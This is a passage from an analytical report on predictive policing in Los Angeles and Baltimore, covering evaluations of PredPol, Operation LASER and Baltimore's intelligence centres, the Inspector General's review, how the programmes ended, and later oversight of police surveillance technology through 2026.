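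|---|---|---|
| Told officers at roll call | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Added a marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Added an unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the marked cars, the property crime data were compatible with anything from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The areas were so small that the five districts without forecasts had only 68 property crimes in 90 days, about one per district each week. The percentages for violent crime are based on even fewer cases, and Ratcliffe and colleagues could offer no theoretical reason for the increases.

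The 31 percent reduction suggests at most that a police car assigned to a few blocks all day deters thieves there, though it is often cited as evidence that predictive policing works. The LAPD's routine with PredPol, like the one Baltimore announced in 2018, was closer to that of the roll-call group, which showed no sign of a benefit.

### What Baltimore took from Chicago

Baltimore's officials argued for intelligence centres mainly by pointing to Chicago. In the first year of Chicago's centres, shootings fell by 33 percent in the districts that had them and by 14 percent citywide, according to The Trace. The citywide figure includes the districts with centres, so shootings in the rest of the city must have fallen by less than 14 percent.

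The comparison is weak because it starts from a peak in violence. In *Developing and Evaluating Chicago's Strategic Decision Support Centers*, Kapustin, Heaton and colleagues (2018) described an unprecedented rise in gun violence in 2016, when homicides increased by almost 60 percent. The centres opened early the next year in some of the neighbourhoods with the worst violence. Shootings there would probably have fallen somewhat without any new technology. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which helped the city create the centres, also presents them as a response to that surge in *Strategic Decision Support Centers*.

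RAND's fuller evaluation, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), appeared in December 2019, 18 months after Baltimore launched its first centres, so it could not have informed the decision to launch them. It estimated reductions of 14.8 percent for robbery, 12.9 percent for burglary and 4.1 percent for battery, according to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019). The reductions were statistically significant for only some of the ten crime categories, including robbery and burglary, according to Science Codex's *District-level, real-time crime centers can help police cut crime levels*.

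These results are respectable, though well short of 33 percent. RAND's estimates cover the centres as a whole and do not show how much of the reduction, if any, came from the forecasting software, so it is unclear whether a centre without the software would have worked as well.

### Four Baltimore centres and ten years of records

Lawrence and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of Baltimore's own centres. They used crime records from April 2013 to June 2023 to compare the Central, Eastern, Southwestern and Western districts, where centres opened on different dates, with the city's other five districts, which never had one.

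The Western and Eastern districts had some of the worst violence in the city, so no single district would have been a good match for either. The researchers therefore used a micro-synthetic control, which weights thousands of blocks in the other five districts so that together they have the same past crime and the same census and property characteristics as the district being studied. Crime in the weighted blocks after the centre opens is an estimate of what would have happened in the district without it. The difference between this estimate and the district's actual crime is the estimated effect.

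If a district and its weighted blocks each recorded 1,000 assaults a year until the district's centre opened, and the district recorded 1,100 a year afterwards while the blocks recorded 1,050, the estimated effect would be 50 extra assaults a year. A citywide shock such as the pandemic would affect both sides and largely cancel out, but anything else that changed only in the district, such as the arrival of gunshot sensors, would count as an effect of the centre.

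The results differed among the four centres, but recorded crime generally rose after they opened. The increases were clearest for crimes against people and for outdoor incidents. Lawrence and colleagues thought the centres had probably helped police detect and document crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

That explanation is plausible, since cameras and gunshot sensors mostly pick up what happens on the street. In a hypothetical district with 100 assaults, police record 50. After a centre opens, assaults fall to 90, but officers learn of two-thirds of them and record 60. Recorded assaults have then risen by 20 percent even though actual assaults have fallen by 10 percent.

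The same 60 records could also mean that assaults had risen to 120 and police were still learning of only half. The totals alone don't show which happened. Knowing how police learned of each crime would help, because better detection should mostly add incidents that police found themselves, while a real increase should also bring more calls from victims.

Shootings should be less sensitive to this problem, but the method's estimates are least certain for them. With some 7,000 comparison blocks, many sets of weights match a district's past equally well but give different predictions. *MicroSynth*, part of the documentation for the statistics software library mlsynth, describes a re-run of 28 of the study's 32 analyses with another rule for choosing the weights. The predicted totals typically changed by about half a percent for common crimes but by about 12 percent for shootings, so a modest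 effect of the centres on shootings could appear or disappear depending on the software used.

The re-run also revealed a misprint in the study's appendix, which lists 1,467 property crimes in the Western District over twelve 30-day periods, but the data contain 1,741.

Homicides are the hardest crimes to miss, so better detection should barely change the count. Baltimore's Eastern and Western districts had 104 homicides in 2017, the last full year before their centres opened, and 112 in 2019, the first full year with both centres running. Homicides in the rest of the city went from 238 to 236.

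An increase of eight could easily be due to chance, and nobody knows how many people would have died in those districts without the centres. However, if killings had fallen by 33 percent, as shootings did in Chicago, the two districts would have had about 70 deaths.

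## How the Los Angeles programmes were examined and ended

The Police Commission ordered a review of PredPol and Operation LASER in August 2018, almost seven years after patrols began under both. It acted at the request of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group in Skid Row, a poor district of central Los Angeles. The group, led by Hamid Khan, wants to abolish the police, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs*.

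### The coalition's campaign

The coalition had opposed police surveillance since 2012. It relied heavily on public records requests and sued when the LAPD withheld documents. In March 2018 it sued for records on LASER. Through the suit, it obtained the October 2017 checklist for scoring "chronic offenders" and a request to the Justice Department to extend LASER's grant, according to The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*. According to the request, LASER then covered mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods in the south and centre of the city, and the LAPD wanted to expand it to more areas.

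The Appeal also found one man's complete, unredacted work-up in an LAPD presentation online. Within six weeks, officers had stopped him twice on each of four days. If each stop earned a point, the eight stops added more to his score than an arrest with a handgun, which earned five.

In May 2018 the coalition published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, based on the police documents, a survey and focus groups. It described the programmes as a "racist feedback loop" that kept sending police to neighbourhoods they had always policed heavily. The Intercept (2018) reported that a very small share of residents in the survey accounted for most encounters with the police. The survey cannot show how many of those encounters resulted from LASER or PredPol. One focus group member thought officers "already know who you are by the time they stop you". This was possible for people on a bulletin,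 but officers also know people from ordinary patrols.

According to Community Resource Hub, an online library for campaigners, the authors considered policing violent by design and so did not want better oversight. Yet a petition on the campaign site MoveOn, *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!*, asked the commission for a thorough audit and an end to both programmes. Its supporters wanted the audit to expose human rights violations, but the Inspector General later treated the audit as a way to find out how the programmes worked and how to improve them.

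### The hearing and the quiet suspension

The commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing on 24 July 2018. The Inspector General's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and the coalition gave presentations, as did LAPD commanders, who defended the programmes. Jamie Garcia of the coalition said that data "will always be used to criminalize Black, brown and poor people", according to Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* (2018). Michel Moore, who had been chief for less than a month and had inherited both programmes from Charlie Beck, supported an audit.

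On 14 August the commissioners voted to have the Inspector General review LASER, PredPol and the survey company ELUCD. After the July meeting, the LAPD had already told its areas to stop entering people into the chronic-offender database, and in August it suspended the whole person-based part of LASER.

The department did not tell the public that it had suspended the list. According to MuckRock, Garcia learned of the suspension seven months later from the Inspector General's report. The coalition had spent those months campaigning against a list that the department had stopped using.

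### What the Inspector General examined

The Inspector General, Mark Smith, released the review on 8 March 2019, and the commission discussed it on 12 March, the date on its cover. His staff interviewed officers and analysts in eight police areas, two in each of the LAPD's four bureaus. They also analysed the chronic-offender database, the bulletins, and the dashboards that recorded crime and police time in each zone.

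When the staff asked for documents on how the programmes worked, the department supplied some slides and two sets of basic instructions for the chronic-offender part. These did not explain which offences counted as violent crime, whether possessing a gun counted as using one, or how to decide that someone belonged to a gang. They also gave analysts no guidance on arrests that prosecutors had rejected. The staff found no formal orders or manual sections on LASER.

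Training was also informal. Officers from the LAPD's South Bureau visited each area before it started using LASER, but staff who joined later sometimes learned the job only from the person they were replacing. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General thought this helped explain why practices differed so much among the areas it visited.

| Practice | Areas, out of 8 |
|---|---|
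| Chose people from officers' verbal or other informal referrals | 5 |
| Did not use the points system at all | 2 |
| Listed people arrested only for property crimes | 3 |
| Did not make a separate bulletin for every listed person | 5 |
| Sent listed people a letter | 4 |
| Did nothing to follow up | 2 |

The staff thought many areas had good reasons for their changes, and some had stopped giving officers bulletins because residents objected. But the points were supposed to protect residents from arbitrary selection, and they no longer did so where an officer's recommendation was enough to put someone on the list.

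The bulletins also varied between areas. Of the 16 areas that submitted any, nine used the format that the City Attorney had approved, which warned that a listing did not justify a stop. One area's bulletins instead advised officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The law requires an officer to have that suspicion before deciding on the stop. Three areas had made bulletins although they had not yet joined LASER. Newton, the pilot area, could supply only four and told the staff that its officers had never received them.

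### Who was on the list

The database held 637 people when the LAPD suspended it. It had 234 active entries for 233 people, because one person appeared twice. Analysts marked someone active by ticking a box and did not record the date, so nobody could work out how long a person had been on the list.

The database also had no field for race, so Smith's staff looked up the race of each active person. They then compared the group's racial makeup with that of the 82,808 arrests the LAPD made for serious violent crimes from 2012 to 2018.

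| Group | Active people on the list | Violent crime arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |
| Men, all groups | 93% | 79% |

Of the 233 people on the list, 196 (84 percent) were Black or Latino. The Inspector General's office did not call this disproportionate, because the same groups accounted for 83 percent of the violent crime arrests. It found a mismatch only for sex, with men over-represented.

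This comparison is relevant to a programme aimed at violent offenders, and it shows that analysts did not add a large racial skew to the one already in the arrests. It cannot show whether the arrests were fair, which the coalition disputed. Black people make up far less than 31 percent of the city's population, so a comparison with the population would have shown them to be heavily overrepresented on the list.

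Violent crime arrests are also a poor benchmark if many people were on the list for other reasons. Only 255 of the 637 people on the list had detailed scores. Of these, 44 percent had one violent crime arrest or none, and about half had no gun arrest. News reports applied these figures to all 637 people.

The 44 percent figure is uncertain because the staff estimated each person's violent crime arrests by dividing their points by five. Under LASER's original rules, this method could never show more than one arrest, however many violent crimes were on the person's record. Under the 2017 rules, analysts were supposed to count only the last two years, yet some people's points implied as many as 18 violent crime arrests, so some analysts had probably counted whole criminal records. The true share with little history of violence could be higher or lower than 44 percent.

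A further 112 people, 37 of them active, had no points, while one person had 101 points. The staff selected 101 active people for closer review, mostly those with the highest and lowest scores in each area, and received no bulletin for 42 of them.

### What happened to the people listed

The staff read all 2,250 updates in the database. About a third described arrests, 14 percent described traffic or pedestrian stops, and 7 percent recorded a letter. Another 29 percent described attempts to check on, find or watch someone, and officers could not find the person in about 70 percent of those. Almost a third of the people in the database had no updates.

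For about half of the recorded activity, including most of the arrests and stops, the staff could not tell whether LASER was the cause. An officer who arrested a listed person might have been looking for him, or might have known nothing about the list. The finding that LASER had a limited direct effect on most people therefore depends on records that often did not show why police had acted.

The staff also looked for evidence of harm in complaints and use-of-force reports. They found one complaint that appeared to come from a person's place on the list and one minor use of force connected with LASER. These low counts are weak evidence that the programme did little harm, because half of the areas visited did not send letters to the people listed, and people who did not know they were on a list could not complain.

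### Why nobody could measure the effect

LASER's purpose had also changed. Its designers wanted to remove violent people from a neighbourhood, so an arrest was a success. Later instructions emphasised deterrence, which meant the same arrest would count as a failure. Some areas simply used the list to keep track of people.

The zones were easier to evaluate, and the results were mixed. From 2017 to 2018, police time in the zones rose by 5 percent and violent crime there fell by 5 percent, but violent crime also fell by 4 percent in the rest of the same police areas. In the last quarter of 2018, police spent 17 percent less time in the zones than a year earlier, yet violent crime fell by 9 percent. The zones did better than the streets outside them in seven of 13 areas, about what chance would produce.

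The records of police time were too unreliable for a better test because they included thousands of hours when cars were parked empty at police buildings. The only earlier evaluations the staff knew of came from JSS, the firm that helped design LASER. In January 2018 the firm still credited LASER with reducing homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012.

Smith's staff did even less analysis of PredPol's effect. Vehicle crime fell by 3 percent in 2018, but the records of time spent in the boxes were so inconsistent that the staff did not compare them with crime in each area. They did not test the algorithm or work out who lived near the boxes, as The Markup later did. They summarised the two published papers on the Los Angeles trials without mentioning that PredPol's founders had co-written them.

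The Inspector General's office did not recommend ending either programme. It wanted written rules, approved by the commission, that would let listed people know their status and appeal it, limit how often police could contact them, and drop the requirement for a minimum number of names. It also asked for regular public reports and independent evaluations. The coalition replied that the LAPD should "stop legitimizing harmful predictive policing programs by attempting to 'reform' them".

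### The end of LASER

The campaigners soon got more than the review had recommended when Moore wrote to the commissioners on 5 April 2019 that officers would no longer use the Chronic Offender Bulletins. Three days earlier, graduate students at UCLA had written to the commissioners asking them to reject the research on PredPol because Jeff Brantingham had helped create the product he was evaluating.

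At a meeting on 9 April, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the LAPD would not suspend its location-based tools until it had finished revising them. When Moore replied that officers needed PredPol, Bonner compared his approach to "working on your car as it drives down the highway", according to Courthouse News. Moore also credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years. A month earlier, the Inspector General had warned against drawing strong conclusions from the figures.

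The commissioners told the department to report back but did not order it to stop. The next day, Moore and other commanders ended LASER. The department's spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," according to the Los Angeles Times. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith called the decision a "recognition that the programs have eroded public trust". The coalition welcomed the decision but continued its lawsuit, which was due for trial that August, because it wanted to know how the zones had affected residents.

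### The end of PredPol

The LAPD used PredPol for another year. In October 2019, the month the commission voted on the programme, the coalition got 450 academics to sign a letter rejecting the thinking behind PredPol's algorithm. Then the pandemic hurt the city's finances. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, Moore announced that the LAPD would "immediately discontinue the use of PredPol and its associated reports", citing a freeze on new contracts and the mayor's orders to cut spending.

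Moore told the commission on 21 April that it was "a hard decision". He said he had to spend PredPol's projected cost of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on more central work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD will end controversial program that aimed to predict crime* (2020). Moore had previously denied that PredPol unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Khan disputed Moore's explanation, telling BuzzFeed News, "This was clearly the community rising up."

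Moore's figure seems to conflict with the Inspector General's finding a year earlier that the LAPD was getting the software free. The department's nine-year agreement with the company was about to expire, according to TNW's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The company had probably planned to charge for a new one, which would explain why a freeze on new contracts mattered.

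Money probably explains the timing. Six months earlier the coalition had been trying to overturn the commission's vote, and nothing else in the public record changed as sharply as the budget. The campaigners' claim better explains why PredPol was so easy to cut. Their request had led to the review, which found no reliable evidence that PredPol reduced crime. With such evidence, the chief would have had a better case for funding it.

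### Who could have stopped the programmes

The Police Commission sets the LAPD's policy and could have told the chief, Moore, to stop either programme at any time, but he made the decision to end both. The City Council controls the budget, but it had little power over either programme because they used federal grants and free software.

LASER ran for seven years and seven months, and PredPol for eight years and five months. The department suspended the chronic-offender list within weeks of the commission's special meeting, before the Inspector General had published any figures. LASER ended less than nine months after the meeting, and PredPol ended 21 months after it.

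The commission had most influence when it asked questions in public. The LAPD pulled back from LASER twice, each time soon after a hearing, although commissioners had not ordered it to. This may have been easier because Moore was a new chief and had not launched the programmes himself. Before the hearings, the LAPD had been able to expand both programmes for almost seven years without publishing rules or results. The review that exposed this began only because a group that wanted to abolish the police had asked for it.

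Other cities went further than Los Angeles, where Moore's decisions did not bind a later chief as a law would. In 2020 Santa Cruz, whose police had used PredPol before the LAPD did, banned predictive policing. New Orleans and Oakland also banned various police technologies, according to The Intercept (2021).

### What the successor kept

In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the LAPD launched a replacement called Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing. Moore said then that the department's analysts had similar tools that could do the work for the time being. The official guidebook is Hackman, Medina and colleagues' *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (2021). Its ten authors were all LAPD officers, including David Gamero, who had presented LASER in 2013.

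| Part | Before | In the guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| Places | LASER zones, drawn around gun and violent crime | Neighborhood Engagement Areas, where crime has risen in the past year |
| Maps | PredPol boxes and heat maps | "Algorithm-generated density maps" for property crime, and heat maps |
| People | At least 12 top scorers in each area | People on parole, probation or similar supervision, and wanted people |
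| Analysts | Crime Intelligence Detail | The same team, merged with the area's other crime analysts |
| Software | Palantir | Palantir |
| Dosage | Time in zones and boxes, from car locations | Time in "focus areas", from officers' locations |

The place-based part changed least. Analysts still use crime records to pick out small areas, and the department still tracks how long officers spend there. But the guidebook puts more weight on fixing street lights, working with residents and asking them whether a problem has improved. It also recommends concentrating on one or two blocks at a time, a much smaller area than a LASER zone. An internal operations guide from 2020, which the coalition obtained, defines the new areas as "neighborhoods experiencing crime and low community engagement", according to Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas (NEAs)*. An area could therefore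 be selected partly because its residents avoided the police.

The guidebook's limits on data are loose. Hackman and colleagues promised that analysts looking for crime trends would use "only the following four data elements": the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and the day of the week. But the list includes a fifth item, "any other necessary elements for investigations or operations", such as information about suspects.

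The person-based part is narrower. It has no points, so a street stop can no longer raise someone's ranking, and no minimum number of names. Police can focus only on people who are under supervision for a crime or whom they have legal grounds to arrest. This is close to what the Inspector General had suggested. But the department had told him that it would limit the new programme to people with a history of serious violence, and the guidebook also lets commanders include property crimes. In an area with many car thefts, officers could check on residents on probation or parole with a conviction for stealing cars. Many people under supervision must accept searches, so police may have more power over them than they had over people on the old list.

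The Inspector General had also recommended a way for people to appeal. The guidebook provides for a records check if someone disputes an enforcement action that relied on a warrant, parole or probation database. This would help someone the police had mistaken for another person, but not someone who thought the police attention was unfair.

Critics called the new programme a rebranding. The Guardian's Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reported that it shared many of the old programmes' flaws, and the coalition's report *Automating Banishment* made a similar case. The label fits the place-based part fairly well but the person-based part poorly, because the new programme dropped the scoring and the fixed quota, which had attracted some of the strongest criticism. Law professor Andrew Ferguson made a different objection, telling CBS News that the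 lesson of the audit was to bring the people affected into the room "before you decide the next one".

### The tools of 2026

In January 2022 the LAPD said it remained committed to "data-informed community policing strategies". It is unclear whether the department still uses software to forecast crime. Public arguments in 2026 have been about tools that collect information, mainly automatic licence plate readers, which photograph passing cars and record the time and place.

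In July 2026 the LAPD let its contract for plate readers from Flock Safety, a surveillance company, expire. Dean Gialamas, the LAPD's chief information officer, said the department wanted more protection for the data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). On 14 July the Police Commission was due to consider suspending plate readers until there was more oversight and public comment, according to *LA Police Commission to Consider Suspending Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Nine days later the department was negotiating a new contract with Flock, Barajas (2026) reported in *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?*. By late September the department had approval for a plate reader pilot, and a technology contract with Axon, which makes body cameras, was going to the City Council, according to *LAPD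 ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026).

PredPol had much less outside scrutiny when the LAPD adopted it. But donations can still fund police technology. CityHallPass' *Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners agenda, Dec 8, 2026* (2026) lists a $1 million donation for a programme that sends drones to emergencies as one of 24 consent items, which boards usually approve together without debate.

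The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has moved on to real-time crime centres, which combine licence-plate readings with other live data, according to its *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026). NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that some experts worry more about the software behind such centres than about the plate readers, because the software brings so much information together.

Outsiders now have less data to check the LAPD's work. The department wrote in its guidebook that anyone could download its crime records and "conduct independent analyses". By June 2026, while moving to a new records system, the LAPD had removed the block where each crime happened from its public data, according to *Take Action* (2026) by SpotCrime, a company with a commercial interest because it makes crime maps from police data. Without block locations, researchers cannot use the public records to test whether police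 patrol the areas with the most reported crime.

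## How Baltimore's programme was overseen

When Baltimore's intelligence centres opened in 2018, the mayor and City Council had little say over how the police would use them. The police department had been a state agency since around the Civil War, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Under Watch* (2021), an article on surveillance in the city.

### Who could control the police

The city's power lay mainly in appointments and money. The mayor could hire and fire the police commissioner, as Catherine Pugh had done that January. The council voted on the police budget. The five-member Board of Estimates awarded contracts and supervised purchases by the police and other city agencies.

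The board's most relevant vote came in March 2019, when it approved $635,000 to extend a contract with Strategic Focus, which "oversees the predictive policing program", according to WMAR 2 News' *Baltimore police extend program to prevent crime*. The company gave the police daily, weekly and monthly crime briefings and developed strategies for reducing crime in the Eastern and Western districts. The vote came a day after the Los Angeles Police Commission discussed its Inspector General's critical review of PredPol and Operation LASER. That left the board little time to consider the review, although Pugh had named Los Angeles as a model for the centres.

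The Maryland Code's *§ 4-1005. Strategic decision support centers* (2019) also required the governor to give the two centres $100,000 a year from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Its definition of a centre includes developing "predictive" ways to detect and investigate crime. This shows what legislators thought the centres were for, but analysts may have used them differently.

Baltimore's voters approved local control of the police in November 2022, but had to vote again in November 2024 to remove a city charter clause that still barred the council from interfering with the commissioner's powers. Local control was a "hard-fought victory", according to the University of Maryland Carey School of Law's *CJSJ Written Testimony Baltimore City Council Public Safety Committee Hearing* (2025), by which time the first centres were seven years old.

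The federal court had stronger powers than any city body, but only over matters in the consent decree. Judge James Bredar can enforce the decree as a court order. In October 2017 he appointed a monitoring team, led by Kenneth Thompson of the law firm Venable, to act as his agent. The team reviews the department's policies, training and conduct and advises him on whether to approve changes, according to the Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team's *First Comprehensive Re-Assessment* (2020). The Justice Department, which brought the case, can ask the court to enforce the decree.

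### The objections of 2018

Pugh and Police Commissioner Darryl De Sousa announced the centres less than two months before they were due to open. In that time, critics asked what the software would do. Meredith Curtis Goode, communications director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland, called the plan "tech-washing" and a way to bring back strategies that the city claimed to have given up. She wrote that before using any such tool, the police should disclose which data it used and how it weighted them, so that the public could judge whether those choices were appropriate.

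Her argument about data was strong for Baltimore, because the Justice Department had found that the police's records of stops were incomplete and racially skewed. Other parts of her case were weaker. She suggested that directed patrols might only move crime to another time or place, but most studies of hot spots policing have not found this. She also credited Baltimore Ceasefire, a community peace movement, with a recent drop in violence. That claim had the same weakness as Chicago's claim about its own centres.

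Lawrence Grandpre, research director of the Baltimore think tank Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, warned of a feedback loop. He told WMAR 2 News that once the algorithm included past arrests in poor and Black neighbourhoods, "it is just going to look objective" to send more police there. He compared improving the data to "shifting deck chairs on the Titanic". *Predicting more biased policing in Baltimore*, a commentary in The Baltimore Sun on 10 April 2018, argued that residents should know about the method's bias problems before the police began using it.

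In response, De Sousa offered residents a walking tour of the centres "so they know exactly what we are gonna do". He had already said that the department would eventually share its algorithms.

There is no sign that the department kept the second promise. De Sousa resigned before either centre opened, and his successors do not appear to have published an algorithm, a list of inputs or a test of accuracy. In its reply to Mark Harris's records request, the department ruled out only PredPol. Almost three years after the launch, the Pulitzer Center article still listed predictive policing among technologies "under consideration or in use" in the city, without saying which. Records could also be expensive. For the same article, the police wanted $49,816 to release emails and other records about a doorbell camera rebate.

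### The disclosure rule

The public did not have to rely on De Sousa's word, because the consent decree already required the police to publicly disclose any new type of equipment or technology for enforcement, or for overseeing enforcement, before deploying it. The disclosure must state what the technology is and how the police intend to use it.

The department finalised a procedure for this, Policy 606, only in September 2019, 15 months after the centres opened. But its disclosure of ShotSpotter is written in the future tense and gives May 2018 as the start date, so it could evidently announce a new tool without a written procedure. The delay therefore does not explain why the department published nothing about forecasting software.

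The version of the policy in the Baltimore Police Department's *Technology & Equipment Disclosure* (2021) covers investigative tools, weapons, surveillance equipment and even office systems for training and scheduling. Disclosures must include the cost, the source of the money and, where relevant, how the police will store and use the data. Staff who want to acquire something outside the city's purchasing process must tell the department's chief technology officer. The main exception is for more of the same equipment, or upgrades that add no new features.

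The policy would not have met the demand that Curtis Goode made in 2018. It does not require the police to explain how a program weighs its inputs, test its accuracy, or estimate its effect on different racial groups. Nor do they have to ask for comments or get approval before using the tool, apart from any vote on the contract. An entry stating that the department would use software to forecast robberies and plan patrols, with a price and a note on data storage, would probably have satisfied the policy.

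### What the department has disclosed

In October 2026 the department's disclosure page, last updated on 31 August, listed about two dozen items, from pistols to padded helmets for people in custody. The table shows those closest to the work of an intelligence centre.

| Technology | Use the police disclosed | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter (2018) | Detecting and locating gunfire | None; Bloomberg Philanthropies paid |
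| Surveillance planes (2020) | Tracking people and vehicles from crime scenes | None; Arnold Ventures and other charities paid |
| Cell-site simulator (2022) | Finding phones by imitating a cell tower | $920,000 |
| Computer Square modules (planned for 2026) | Transcribing jail calls; logging staff use of cameras and plate readers | None |
| Axon (2026) | Body cameras, Tasers and records, with AI that can transcribe recordings and draft reports | $153,217,966.56 over ten years |
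| BackTrace (2026) | Finding links between people, vehicles, addresses and arrests | $150,000 for 12 months |

Like Palantir's work for the LAPD, BackTrace combines records from many police sources and looks for relationships among them. The Baltimore Police Department calls it "a powerful intelligence platform" but does not name the sources or say whether someone with no criminal record could appear in the results. This description meets the rule's requirements for type and use but gives residents little information.

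The Axon entry is vaguer. It describes the AI functions as "for potential use", so it is unclear which of them the police will turn on. The Board of Estimates approved the contract in May 2026 although Motorola, a competitor, had told it that the price could be much lower, according to Baltimore Brew's *After Motorola says it could drastically cut the price of police contract* (2026). Derek Canton, the department's chief technology officer, replied that combining Axon's products with another company's would be "absolutely disruptive".

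As in 2024, the page has no entry for forecasting software. Several explanations are possible:

- The police may never have bought any. This fits their denial about PredPol and their later use of patrol zones based on past crime.
- Analysts may have made forecasts with mapping software that the department already owned, which would not count as a new type of technology.
- Strategic Focus may have supplied the predictions as a service. The page has no entry for the company, and Policy 606 covers systems and equipment, which a contractor's briefings are not.
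- The police may have used forecasting software and failed to list it. The page still omits licence plate readers, mentioning them only as something that intelligence centre staff will soon have to log.

The department is less likely to have listed a forecasting product and later deleted it, because the page still has an entry for the surveillance planes, whose contract the city cancelled in 2021. A free product would not have been exempt either, since the page lists Kaiden AI, a free training program.

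The Strategic Focus contract is the most useful evidence because it connects public money to something called predictive policing in Baltimore. WMAR 2 News described the work as briefings and advice, so the name may have meant little more than regular analysis of recent crime. But the company could have used forecasting software to prepare its briefings, and no public document shows whether it did.

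### What the monitors checked

The monitors' reports also leave it unclear whether any forecasting took place. The technology sections of their 2020 reassessment and of the Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team's *Tenth Semiannual Report* (2024) restate the duty to disclose, then cover record-keeping and other systems that the decree requires. Neither section mentions forecasting software or the intelligence centres. This is weak evidence that no forecasting took place, because the monitors were measuring progress on the decree's requirements, which did not include testing an algorithm.

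In 2020 the monitors reported that the department's old record systems led officers to under-report stops and pat-downs that did not end in an arrest, and made the analysis of stops, searches and arrests that the decree required "impracticable, if not impossible". As a result, for at least the centres' first two years, nobody could reliably work out whether the patrols the centres directed had changed whom officers stopped.

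The department has since replaced those systems, and the monitors began their first comprehensive assessment of stops, pat-downs and searches in the last quarter of 2024. They planned to review between 200 and 233 encounters of six kinds, such as vehicle stops and searches without a request for consent. The categories do not distinguish officers a centre had sent to a block from officers there for other reasons. The assessment can show whether stops were lawful and whether they differed by race, but it was not designed to trace a difference to a forecast or a map.

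The court's oversight of software has focused on tools that monitor police officers. The decree requires an early intervention system, similar to the LAPD's TEAMS II, to flag officers at risk of misconduct. The department chose a product from Benchmark Analytics for about $2.5 million over five years. The monitors' 2024 report covers the system's data, policies and training in detail.

On 29 January 2026 Bredar and the monitors found the police in full compliance with all 12 paragraphs of the technology section. The Baltimore Police Department's *Baltimore Police Found in Full and Effective Compliance in Technology and Recruitment* (2026) cites the launch of the department's web page as the evidence of compliance on disclosure. The page is useful and the police keep it up to date, but its existence does not prove that it is complete. The police must stay in compliance for a year, until 29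 January 2027, a day after the next public hearing listed by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland.

### What forced other secrets out

Baltimore's police had kept more intrusive tools secret before the decree. In 2015 a detective testified that the department had used cell-site simulators about 4,300 times in eight years without telling judges or defence lawyers. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the FBI. Officers used a simulator to track Kerron Andrews's phone to an apartment, where they found him and a gun. A judge ruled that using the device without a warrant was an illegal search and excluded the gun from evidence. When the department disclosed a new simulator in 2022, it said investigators need a court order to use it except in emergencies.

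In 2016 the police had a private company film the city from planes without telling the public or elected officials. A journalist later revealed the flights. When the planes returned in 2020, the decree was in force, and the police announced the flights in advance. They said the planes would fly about 40 hours a week and record more than 90 percent of the city, and that each person would appear as a single pixel in the footage.

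The ACLU and Grandpre's organisation sued to stop the programme in April 2020, before the first flight. A judge refused to block it, and the planes flew from May to October. The city cancelled the contract in February 2021. That June, a federal appeals court ruled the programme unconstitutional because the recordings let police reconstruct people's movements over many days without a warrant.

New York University's Policing Project, which the police had hired to evaluate the programme's effect on civil liberties, used flight data to find that 99 percent of the flights centred on East and West Baltimore, which are predominantly Black. The announcement to residents had described coverage of nearly the whole city.

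A forecast is harder to expose than a surveillance plane or a phone tracker, which can produce evidence that a defendant may contest in court. If an officer goes to a block because of a forecast and sees a drug sale there, the case rests on what the officer saw. The defence has little reason to ask why the officer was there and may never learn about the forecast.

### The 2020 budget decision

The council had its clearest chance to question the centres in June 2020, when the police asked for money to increase their number from two to four. George Floyd's murder had set off protests across the country, and demonstrators painted "Defund the Police" on the street outside Baltimore's City Hall while the council debated a proposed police budget of $550 million. Brandon Scott, the council president, had just won the Democratic primary for mayor. He led the council in cutting more than $22 million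 of planned increases, including the money for the new centres.

Scott told The Trace that "there was no official data analysis provided on how the program was effective". He said he could not support new centres without knowing whether the existing ones worked, especially during a pandemic. He had long wanted to cut police spending and might have opposed the expansion anyway, but his objection was sound. The centres had been open for two years, and killings in their districts had risen slightly in the first full year.

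The centres also had supporters outside the police. Daniel Webster, who directed the Center for Gun Policy and Research at Johns Hopkins University, called them "spot-on with what Baltimore needs", because the city needed good intelligence to respond to its most serious violence. James Timpson of the anti-violence group Roca Baltimore said that information from the centres had "helped save some young people's lives", describing cases he knew in which officers warned his group about a dispute before anyone was shot. Webster was judging the approach, and neither he nor Timpson was defending an algorithm or offering the kind of analysis that Scott wanted.

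Scott became mayor that December. By June 2022 the city had four centres, as many as the police had asked for in 2020. The public record contains no explanation for his change of position. One likely reason is that the centres had begun supplying intelligence to the Group Violence Reduction Strategy, a programme his administration supported. There is no sign that the police had produced the missing analysis by then, and the first thorough evaluation of the four centres appeared only in 2025.
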